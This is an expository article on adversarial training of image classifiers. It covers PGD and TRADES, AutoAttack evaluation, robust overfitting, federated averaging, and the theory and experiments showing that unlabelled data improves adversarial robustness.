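# Adversarial training with unlabelled and distributed data

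## Adversarial training, and its need for labels and central data

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. At each training step, an attack alters the training examples so that the current model does badly on them, and the model then learns from the altered versions. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers. The standard method requires every training image to have a correct label and all the images to be stored in one place. Many real collections meet neither condition, because labelling costs money and data on phones or in hospitals may have to stay there. Researchers have therefore adapted the method to data with few or no labels, and to data that stay with many separate owners.

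### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. In an early example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adding an imperceptible pattern to a photograph made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, put it in a different class. They attributed this to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. An image has thousands of pixel values, and tiny changes to each of them add up to a large change in the output when they all push it in the same direction.

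The fixed limit is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Most work measures it in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every pixel value change at once, but none by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as cat and ship, the usual budget is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by at most 8. Robustness figures for different budgets or norms are not comparable.

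### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that later work builds on:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and θ the weights of the network. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that minimise this worst-case loss on average over the data distribution D.

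Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so practitioners approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure for each image in a batch is as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
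3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the network's weights on the resulting image, paired with the original label.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$, where Π is the projection. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 for a budget of 8, in pixel units. The recipe has changed little since. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used 10 steps of the same size and estimated that one such training iteration takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

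Goodfellow and colleagues had trained against a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the full ε at once and takes far less computation than PGD's repeated steps. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with large values of ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images that a single step can produce and showed no resistance to PGD. They also had some evidence that searching further than PGD would gain little. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

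### TRADES

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust but less accurate on ordinary inputs. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of unchanged CIFAR-10 test images correctly after standard training, and 87.3% after adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the conflict with points on a line whose label flips at every interval of length ε. A classifier that learns the pattern exactly makes no mistakes on unchanged points, but an attacker who can move each point by ε can make it misclassify all of them. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, whether or not an attacker moves the points.

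Their method, TRADES, puts the two aims into separate terms with an adjustable weight β between them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The clean loss L measures the network's error on the unchanged image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL compares the network's class probabilities on the clean image with those on the perturbed one, and is zero when they agree. Zhang and colleagues wrote this term more generally, as a loss between two predictions with weight 1/λ. The KL form appears in papers including *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The order of the two predictions varies between papers. The term is a smoothness loss because it penalises any change in the prediction within the perturbation budget.

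TRADES also uses PGD for its attack, but maximizes the divergence instead of the loss on the label. At the unchanged image, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and an attack that started there would never move. TRADES therefore starts the attack from the image plus a little random noise.

Raising β increases robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. At β = 0.1, its accuracy was 91.3% on clean images and 26.5% under a 20-step PGD attack. These figures were 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5.

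### Where the method uses labels and pooled data

The min-max objective uses the label y in the attack. PGD perturbs the input in the direction that increases the loss on the correct class, so it needs the label to compute that direction.

Adversarial training uses the label y again as the target when the network learns to classify the perturbed image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues described the procedure as a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. Each original image therefore needs a human label, which then serves for every perturbed version within the budget.

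The expectation over D implicitly requires a pooled dataset. In practice, the trainer estimates this expectation with small random batches from the whole dataset, so one party must hold, or at least be able to read, all of it.

TRADES reduces the need for labels. Its attack compares the network's predictions on the original and perturbed images, so it does not use the label y. Zhang and colleagues noted that the smoothness loss can therefore include unlabelled images. The clean loss still needs labels, and it cannot simply be removed, because a network that gives the same answer to every image has a smoothness loss of zero but is useless. TRADES also does not help with data that cannot leave their owners.

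### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run a particular attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack can miss adversarial examples. A weaker attack misses more of them, so the same model gets a higher score. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

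Even PGD with many steps can fail badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced the failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the attack makes no progress. A designer can cause this accidentally, because multiplying all of a network's raw output scores by a large constant pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing its decisions.

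Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, going back each time to the best point so far;
- the same algorithm with a loss that ignores the scale of the output scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
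- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using different kinds of attack helps expose models that withstand one kind but not another. One defence in the study kept 79.67% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack alone, but only 40.22% against all four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. TRADES fell only modestly, from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%. Another CIFAR-10 defence, tested at practically the same perturbation budget, fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, which put it below TRADES despite its higher reported accuracy.

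Accuracy under a weak attack cannot be compared with accuracy under AutoAttack, even with a fixed correction, because the gap between them depends on the model. For networks trained with the modern recipe, the gap can be small. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their 40-step PGD test, which uses a loss other than cross-entropy, gives an accuracy only about one point above AutoAttack's. For a new method, though, the gap is unknown until someone runs the stronger test. AutoAttack's figure is itself still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein proposed the attack as a minimum standard. The highest achievable accuracy also seems to be below 100%. In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of the AutoAttack images made against their best network no longer fitted their original labels, so people's answers on those images were also counted as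 wrong.

### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. In ordinary deep learning, longer training seldom hurts performance on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training it hurts a great deal. From some point on, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training set but falls on test images, an effect they called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, against 10-step PGD, their network reached 56.8% robust test accuracy shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate and had dropped to 48.6% by the end of training.

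The simple remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on images held out from training. A thousand held-out images were enough to get within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint. By stopping plain adversarial training at its best point, Rice and colleagues matched the published TRADES result on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack (57.7%, against 56.6% for TRADES). So part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from when researchers stopped training, and a comparison between two methods means little unless both used the same stopping rule. Of the other remedies they tried, only adding extra images labelled by a standard classifier rather than by people clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it.

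### Three settings with less to work with

Semi-supervised learning uses a small labelled set and a larger unlabelled one. Typically, a model trained on the labelled images assigns each unlabelled image a guessed label, or pseudo-label, and a final model trains on both sets. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes the adversarial version, in which the final training minimises a weighted sum of the adversarial losses on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images. For CIFAR-10, a common choice is the 50,000 labelled training images plus 500,000 similar unlabelled images from elsewhere.

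Self-supervised learning uses no human labels during its main phase, because the training task comes from the images themselves. In contrastive learning, for example, the network must place two altered views of one picture close together and views of different pictures far apart. The result is an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing it (a feature vector). A classifier can be added on top afterwards, usually with some labelled data. Adversarial training normally uses labels as the target for both the attack and the training, so without them it needs a substitute for both.

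Federated learning trains a model on data that cannot be gathered in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to upload. Each phone or institution, called a client, keeps its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. Clients hold different amounts of data, and one user's photos are not a random sample of everyone's, so the data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). A lack of central data is independent of a lack of labels, so clients' data may have plenty of labels or none.

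### One round of federated averaging

The basic algorithm of federated learning is federated averaging, or FedAvg. It works in rounds.

1. The server picks a random subset S of the clients and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Every chosen client k trains the network on its own $n_k$ examples by ordinary gradient descent in small batches, going through its data E times, and ends up with its own weights $w^k$.
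3. The clients send these weights back. No training example leaves its owner.
4. The server averages them in proportion to the amount of data behind each: $w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k$, where n is the number of examples the chosen clients hold between them.

If two clients take part, one with 600 images and one with 200, their weights count for three quarters and one quarter. (The original pseudo-code sums over all clients, which is right only when every client trains in every round.)

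Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not generally give a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on 600 images each from different random starting weights, and their average performed badly. When the two networks started from the same weights, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server starts each round by sending everyone the same model.

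The number of local passes E is a compromise between reducing communication and matching training on pooled data. If every client takes part and takes a single gradient step on all of its data, the average equals one step of gradient descent on the pooled dataset. But training this way takes many rounds, and on phones communication is a bigger constraint than computation. More local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments. However, the result no longer exactly matches pooled training, because each client takes many steps to fit its own data before the server averages the models. The more the clients' data differ, the further apart their models can move before they are averaged.

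## Why robustness needs more data but few extra labels

A network can learn to withstand attacks on nearly all of its training images and still fail on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified about 87% of clean test images correctly but only 47% under PGD attack, some 50 points below its robust accuracy on the training set. They suspected the training set was too small, and proved that for a much simpler kind of data, robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. A year later, other groups proved that the extra examples don't need labels in the same simple setting.

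### Two Gaussian clouds

In Schmidt and colleagues' model, an example x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example equals yμ plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Here μ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner is not given. The two classes therefore form clouds around μ and −μ. The squared length of μ is d, so a typical coordinate of μ has size 1.

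A linear classifier has one weight per coordinate, together written θ, and answers with the sign of the weighted sum $\theta^\top x$. The simplest way to learn the weights from n labelled examples is to flip the sign of every negative example and take the average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

Flipping puts the two clouds on top of each other, so the average approaches μ as n grows.

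An attacker who may change every coordinate by ε does the most damage by moving each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score of the correct class by $\epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, where $\|\theta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write the two error rates as

$$\text{clean error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top\theta - \epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

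where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The fraction in the clean error is the classifier's margin, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

With only a few training examples, the learned weights are mostly noise. Clean accuracy can still be good because the weights' slight agreement with μ adds up over many coordinates, while their errors largely cancel. An attacker gains from every weight, including those that are pure noise, so the errors no longer cancel under attack. Robust classification therefore requires a much better estimate of μ.

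Schmidt and colleagues showed that if σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, one labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy with high probability. For 99% robust accuracy, the averaging rule needs a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, unless ε is so small that one example is again enough. They also proved that with fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the robust error of every learning algorithm stays at practically one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

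The proof of the lower bound treats μ as a random draw. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is $\bar z$, a shrunken version of the sample average. Given these examples, a new positive example follows a Gaussian centred at $\bar z$, and a new negative example follows an equally wide Gaussian centred at $-\bar z$. When n is small compared with σ², the shrinkage is so strong that no coordinate of $\bar z$ exceeds ε. The attacker can then subtract $\bar z$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. This centres both Gaussians at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. The perturbation is fixed for each class, so the attacker does not need to know which classifier it faces.

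### Replacing labelled examples with unlabelled ones

Carmon and colleagues rescaled the model so that a chosen number $n_0$ of labelled examples gives modest clean accuracy. They set $\sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}$ and kept ε below ½. The averaging rule then has a clean error of at most 1/3 on average after $n_0$ labelled examples. Its robust error is at most 0.1% when

$$n \ge 4\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\; n_0,$$

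while no algorithm does appreciably better than one half when

$$n \le \frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d}\; n_0.$$

They then applied self-training, an old method of semi-supervised learning. The learner computes weights from the $n_0$ labelled examples, uses them to give a pseudo-label to each of $\tilde n$ unlabelled examples, and applies the averaging rule again to the pseudo-labelled examples. The final classifier has a robust error of at most 0.1% when

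$$\tilde n \ge 288\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\; n_0.$$

The number of labels stays at $n_0$. Compared with the supervised result, self-training needs 72 times as many inputs, whatever the dimension.

The proof writes the final weights as a sum of signal and noise:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{final}} = \gamma\mu + \bar e$$

Here γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones, and $\bar e$ is the average of noise times pseudo-label over the unlabelled examples. Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the signal, but it still points along μ. If a third of them are wrong, γ is about 1/3, and the proof allows for it to fall as low as 1/6 by chance.

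The noise term needs more care because each pseudo-label depends on the noise in its own example, though only along the direction of the first classifier's weights. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out as usual. The noise left along that one direction is too small to matter, so with enough unlabelled examples the final weights point almost exactly along μ. The factor of 72 comes from conservative bounds in the proof. A signal one sixth as long needs 36 times as many examples, and a loose bound on the noise doubles that.

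### A worked example

Take ε = 0.25, $n_0$ = 10 and d = 10¹³, and let every coordinate of μ be 1 or −1. Then σ is about 3,162, so in any one coordinate the noise is thousands of times larger than the signal. The factor $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is 0.0625 × 1,000,000 = 62,500. The theorems give these numbers:

| Labelled examples | Unlabelled examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | clean error at most 1/3 |
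| up to about 2,600 | none | robust error about 1/2, whatever the algorithm |
| 2.5 million | none | robust error at most 0.1% |
| 10 | 180 million | robust error at most 0.1% |

The upper bounds hold only if 62,500 exceeds a constant that Carmon and colleagues do not specify, so the example illustrates the scale but is not a strict guarantee.

By the error formulas, 10 labelled examples give a margin of about one standard deviation and a clean accuracy of about 84%. An attack removes about 200 standard deviations, so robust accuracy is practically zero. With 2.5 million examples the margin is about 447 standard deviations, more than twice what the attack removes. The averaging rule would become robust after several hundred thousand examples, so the theorem's 2.5 million is more than it needs. The 2,600 figure is a lower bound for every algorithm, and the gap between it and 2.5 million comes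 mostly from the logarithm and the constants.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a similar theorem with a single labelled example, assuming that σ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$. That example gives a first classifier with a clean error below 1%, so nearly all its pseudo-labels are correct. With high probability, $256\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled examples then reduce the robust error to at most 1%. For the ε and d above, that is about 51 million unlabelled examples. However, the problem is much easier, because σ can be at most 56 instead of 3,162.

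A few labels are enough because the two clouds of data points can be found without them. Carmon and colleagues note that principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, would also work in this model. The direction of greatest variation in the unlabelled data runs through both centres, so labels are needed only to determine which end is positive.

### Unlabelled data that do not belong

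Both theorems assume that the unlabelled examples come from the same two clouds as the labelled ones, but many images collected from the web will show none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues modelled this by drawing only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples from the two clouds and the rest from noise centred on zero.

Self-training gives the irrelevant examples pseudo-labels too. These examples add noise but no signal, so the signal shrinks to αγμ while the noise stays the same. To restore the ratio of signal to noise, the total number of unlabelled examples must grow by a factor of 1/α². Since only a fraction α of them are relevant, the number of relevant examples grows by a factor of 1/α. If one in ten is relevant, the worked example needs 18 billion unlabelled examples instead of 180 million, of which 1.8 billion are relevant.

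This method would thus do better if someone first removed the irrelevant examples. Carmon and colleagues also proved that self-training needs at least this many examples, up to a constant factor. Their bound does not cover methods that filter the data.

### How far the model explains image classifiers

The theorem cannot directly explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low, though many papers cite the Gaussian model as a reason. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and at that dimension 8 log d is about 64. With the most favourable values, ε = ½ and $n_0$ = 1, the factor $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is only about 14. Dividing 14 by 64 gives a lower bound of about a fifth of one example, and for larger $n_0$ the bound is an even smaller fraction of $n_0$. It therefore adds no requirement beyond what clean accuracy already needs. The bound exceeds $n_0$ only when d reaches about 145,000, or about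 50 million with the values of the worked example.

CIFAR-10 may still have too few images. The theorem proves that a gap between clean and robust learning can exist in very simple data, and that no algorithm could close it. Experiments are needed to test whether a particular image collection has such a gap. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house-number digits, and tested them with 20-step PGD. Clean accuracy stopped improving at far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

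The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and the noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But first rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed to train a robust network, but it made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

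Several other assumptions of the Gaussian model fail for photographs:

- The best weights for clean accuracy are also nearly the best for robust accuracy when μ has entries of similar size. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training costs clean accuracy.
- A nearly perfect robust classifier exists, and it is linear. Image classes have no such simple boundary, and an attack within the usual budget can change some images so much that people no longer agree with the original label.
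- Wrong pseudo-labels only shorten the estimate of μ. A network that mistakes one sort of cat for a dog will do so in every new batch, and more unlabelled images will then reinforce the mistake.

The last difference matters most for self-training. In the model, enough unlabelled data makes up for a first classifier that is wrong a third of the time, but the proof does not guarantee this for a neural network.

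### Splitting the error into two parts

A second argument for unlabelled data does not depend on Gaussian clouds. Suppose that an attacker finds a perturbed image x′ near x that the classifier f gets wrong. Either f was already wrong on x, or its answer changed between x and x′. Uesato and colleagues used this to bound the adversarial risk, the probability that some perturbation within the budget leads to a wrong answer:

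$$P\big(\exists x': f(x')\neq y\big) \;\le\; P\big(f(x)\neq y\big) + P\big(\exists x': f(x')\neq f(x)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the classification loss, and the second is the smoothness loss. TRADES uses a differentiable version of the same split, and here too only the first term needs labels.

Uesato and colleagues applied it to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 87% clean accuracy and 46% robust accuracy. The network therefore misclassifies about 54% of the attacked test images. The classification loss accounts for 13 of those points, so the smoothness loss must be at least 41. A stronger attack than PGD could only raise that figure. On the training images, the same network had a robust accuracy near 100%, so its predictions were already stable there. This smoothness did not generalise to new images, and unlabelled images provide more places to train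 it.

The split still requires labels. If the network is wrong on an unlabelled image, training for smoothness makes it wrong on the whole neighbourhood around that image. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so the 13% clean error remains until something other than smoothness training corrects it.

Two other papers reached the same idea independently at about the same time. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), by Zhai and colleagues, gives its own decomposition of the expected robust risk and proves that, for a Gaussian mixture, robust generalisation can be almost as easy as ordinary generalisation. According to *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues, 2022), their algorithm trains a network to be accurate on the labelled images and robust on all the images. *Robustness to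 Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (2019), by Najafi and colleagues, uses an adversarial loss to choose soft labels, meaning probabilities over the classes, for the unlabelled images, as Paknezhad and colleagues describe it.

Paknezhad and colleagues attribute vulnerability to the large empty regions between training images, where a network with many spare parameters can put its decision boundary almost anywhere. They added unlabelled points made from Gaussian noise to these regions and trained the network to change its output only gradually there. In their tests, these points improved robustness almost as much as real or synthesised unlabelled images. If that holds more widely, part of the benefit of unlabelled data comes from having more points at which to enforce smoothness, regardless of what the images show.

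### How robust accuracy grows with the training set

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how data affects networks whose output can never change by more than their input does. If such a network scores the correct class far enough above all others, no perturbation within the budget can change its answer. The share of test images with such a lead is the certified robust accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Their budget was 36/255 in the ℓ2 norm, which limits the total length of the perturbation, so their figures are not comparable with those for 8/255 per pixel.

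The experiments used random subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through smaller subsets to keep the amount of computation equal. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy, so tenfold more data would add about 17 points if the trend held. The trend cannot last forever. On MNIST, where accuracy is already high, the gains level off as data is added. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy barely improves at first and then rises. More computation on the same images helped much less than more images. The gains continued with artificially generated images, though they shrank when the network stayed the same size.

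Prach and Lampert do not know why accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of images, but they suggest it may be because the answer on a test image depends on a few of its nearest training images. The chance that the n-th image added becomes one of them is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows like log n.

They also constructed a harder case than the Gaussian model. All coordinates but the last are random signs, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of signs. The last coordinate also gives the label, but its value is tiny. An ordinary classifier looks only at the last coordinate and is always right. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each combination separately. For 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, 23 coordinates are enough to keep the average robust accuracy of any algorithm below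 51%. The average runs over all possible rules, most of which have no pattern, so real images should be easier.

CIFAR-10 contains small but informative features of this kind. Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis to remove the 512 directions in which the images vary most. This left only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached 85% clean accuracy. Certified robust accuracy was 9%, about the level of guessing. When they put back the 16 strongest directions, clean accuracy was 86% and certified robust accuracy was 35%, compared with 94% and 62% on complete images.

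A robust classifier cannot rely on these faint features, but a classifier that assigns pseudo-labels can, because nobody has attacked the unlabelled images. In Prach and Lampert's artificial case, the ordinary classifier would label any number of new examples correctly. Learning the robust rule would still take an enormous number of examples, but people would need to label very few of them.

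## Training on pseudo-labels

Researchers first used adversarial perturbations on unlabelled images to raise clean accuracy when labels were scarce. In 2019, two groups adapted the idea to make networks robust. Both used an ordinary classifier to predict the missing labels, then ran adversarial training on the images with those predicted labels.

### Virtual adversarial training

The usual attack needs the correct label to know which changes do harm. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this need by measuring harm as a change in the network's own prediction. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) adds the following penalty to the ordinary loss on the labelled images:

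$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x+r)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot|x)$ is the network's class probabilities on image x, and $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current weights that the training step treats as constant. The step therefore moves the prediction on the perturbed image towards the prediction on the clean one. *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) explains that the name comes from the "virtual" labels the network itself assigns to the unlabelled images. The smoothness loss in TRADES is nearly the same penalty with a different norm.

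The divergence has zero gradient at r = 0, so the attack uses its curvature instead. For small r,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, r^\top H r,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The largest value within the budget lies along the leading eigenvector of H, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. Power iteration finds this direction by starting from a random vector d and multiplying it by H repeatedly. Nobody has to compute H itself, because Hd is approximately the gradient of the divergence at the nearby point r = ξd, divided by the small number ξ. One multiplication was enough in practice. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, put the cost of the penalty's gradient at no more than two forward and backward passes through the network.

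With an extra term that rewards confident predictions, VAT gave the best semi-supervised clean accuracy of its time on SVHN and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) notes that Miyato and colleagues also compared their perturbations with random ones to show that the adversarial direction matters. But a single step, though quick to compute, is a weak attack, and Carmon and colleagues place VAT's perturbations between random and adversarial.

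### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues carried the self-training of their Gaussian model over to neural networks. Their method, robust self-training (RST), has three steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without any attack.
2. Give every unlabelled image $\tilde x_j$ the class that this classifier finds most probable, as its pseudo-label $\tilde y_j$.
3. Train a second network on both sets by minimising

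$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, x_i, y_i) \;+\; w\sum_{j=1}^{\tilde n} L_{\text{rob}}(\theta, \tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$$

The robust loss $L_{\text{rob}}$ is the TRADES loss with β = 6 and ten PGD steps. The weight w controls how much the pseudo-labelled images count. Carmon and colleagues drew half of each batch from 50,000 labelled images and half from 500,000 unlabelled ones, which makes w equal to 0.1.

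The first classifier labels only unattacked images, so it only has to be accurate, and ordinary training gives higher accuracy than adversarial training. It classified 96.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about ten percentage points more than the robust networks of the time.

### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues proposed a similar method, unsupervised adversarial training (UAT), in three versions. Each adds a loss on the unlabelled images to the adversarial loss on the labelled ones.

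The version with online targets, UAT-OT, uses no pseudo-labels:

$$L_{\text{OT}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

This is VAT's penalty with a ten-step PGD attack instead of a single step. The target is "online" because it changes whenever the network's prediction on the clean image changes.

The version with fixed targets, UAT-FT, trains on the pseudo-label $\hat y(x)$ from an ordinary classifier:

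$$L_{\text{FT}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_\theta(\hat y(x)\,|\,x')$$

It differs from RST only in using plain adversarial training instead of TRADES. The third version, UAT++, sums the two losses, with a weight of 5 on the online loss.

For the online loss, the attack treats the network's most probable class as the true label and searches for an image that the network assigns to another class. Uesato and colleagues found that this worked better than maximising the divergence directly. A random starting point can make the network more confident in its answer, and the gradient of the divergence then points towards even more confidence instead of towards a mistake.

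The constant copy $\hat\theta$ is also essential when there are no pseudo-labels. Without it, the network learned to give every class the same probability on the unlabelled images. This kept the smoothness loss low, but test accuracy stayed close to chance even on clean images.

### What happens to a wrong pseudo-label

Suppose that the labeller mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog. The methods respond differently:

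| Method | Training target for the mislabelled cat |
|---|---|
| UAT-FT | "dog" on the worst perturbed version of the image |
| RST | "dog" on the clean image; perturbed versions must match the network's current answer on the clean image |
| UAT-OT | no pseudo-label; perturbed versions must match the network's current answer |
| UAT++ | "dog" on the worst perturbed version, and agreement with the network's current answer |

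The mistake has the largest effect in UAT-FT, which trains the network to predict "dog" across the whole neighbourhood of the image. In RST, the pseudo-label applies only to the clean image. If the network still predicts "cat" there, perhaps because many similar cats have correct labels, the smoothness loss keeps the neighbourhood at "cat" too. The labeller's mistakes don't affect UAT-OT, but it reinforces the network's own mistakes until other training images correct them.

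Training on a wrong pseudo-label is still useful, because the network learns not to change its prediction when the image is perturbed within the allowed budget. Uesato and colleagues argued that this is the main benefit of the unlabelled images and that label errors should therefore do little damage.

### Experiments with hidden labels

To measure how much labels help, both groups hid some of the labels in a fully labelled dataset. They then compared three networks: one trained on the labelled part alone, one that also used the rest as unlabelled images, and one trained with all the labels. The table gives their robust accuracies.

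| Experiment | Labelled part only | With unlabelled images | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++, CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels, ε = 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| UAT++, SVHN, 1,000 labels, ε = 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| RST, SVHN, 73,000 labels, ε = 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

The UAT experiments used 32,000 unlabelled images on CIFAR-10 and 60,000 on SVHN. The perturbation budget on SVHN was 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The UAT attack was FGSM repeated for 20 small steps, which is fairly weak. For RST, Carmon and colleagues used the 531,000 "extra" images that come with SVHN, and a PGD attack with 100 steps and ten restarts.

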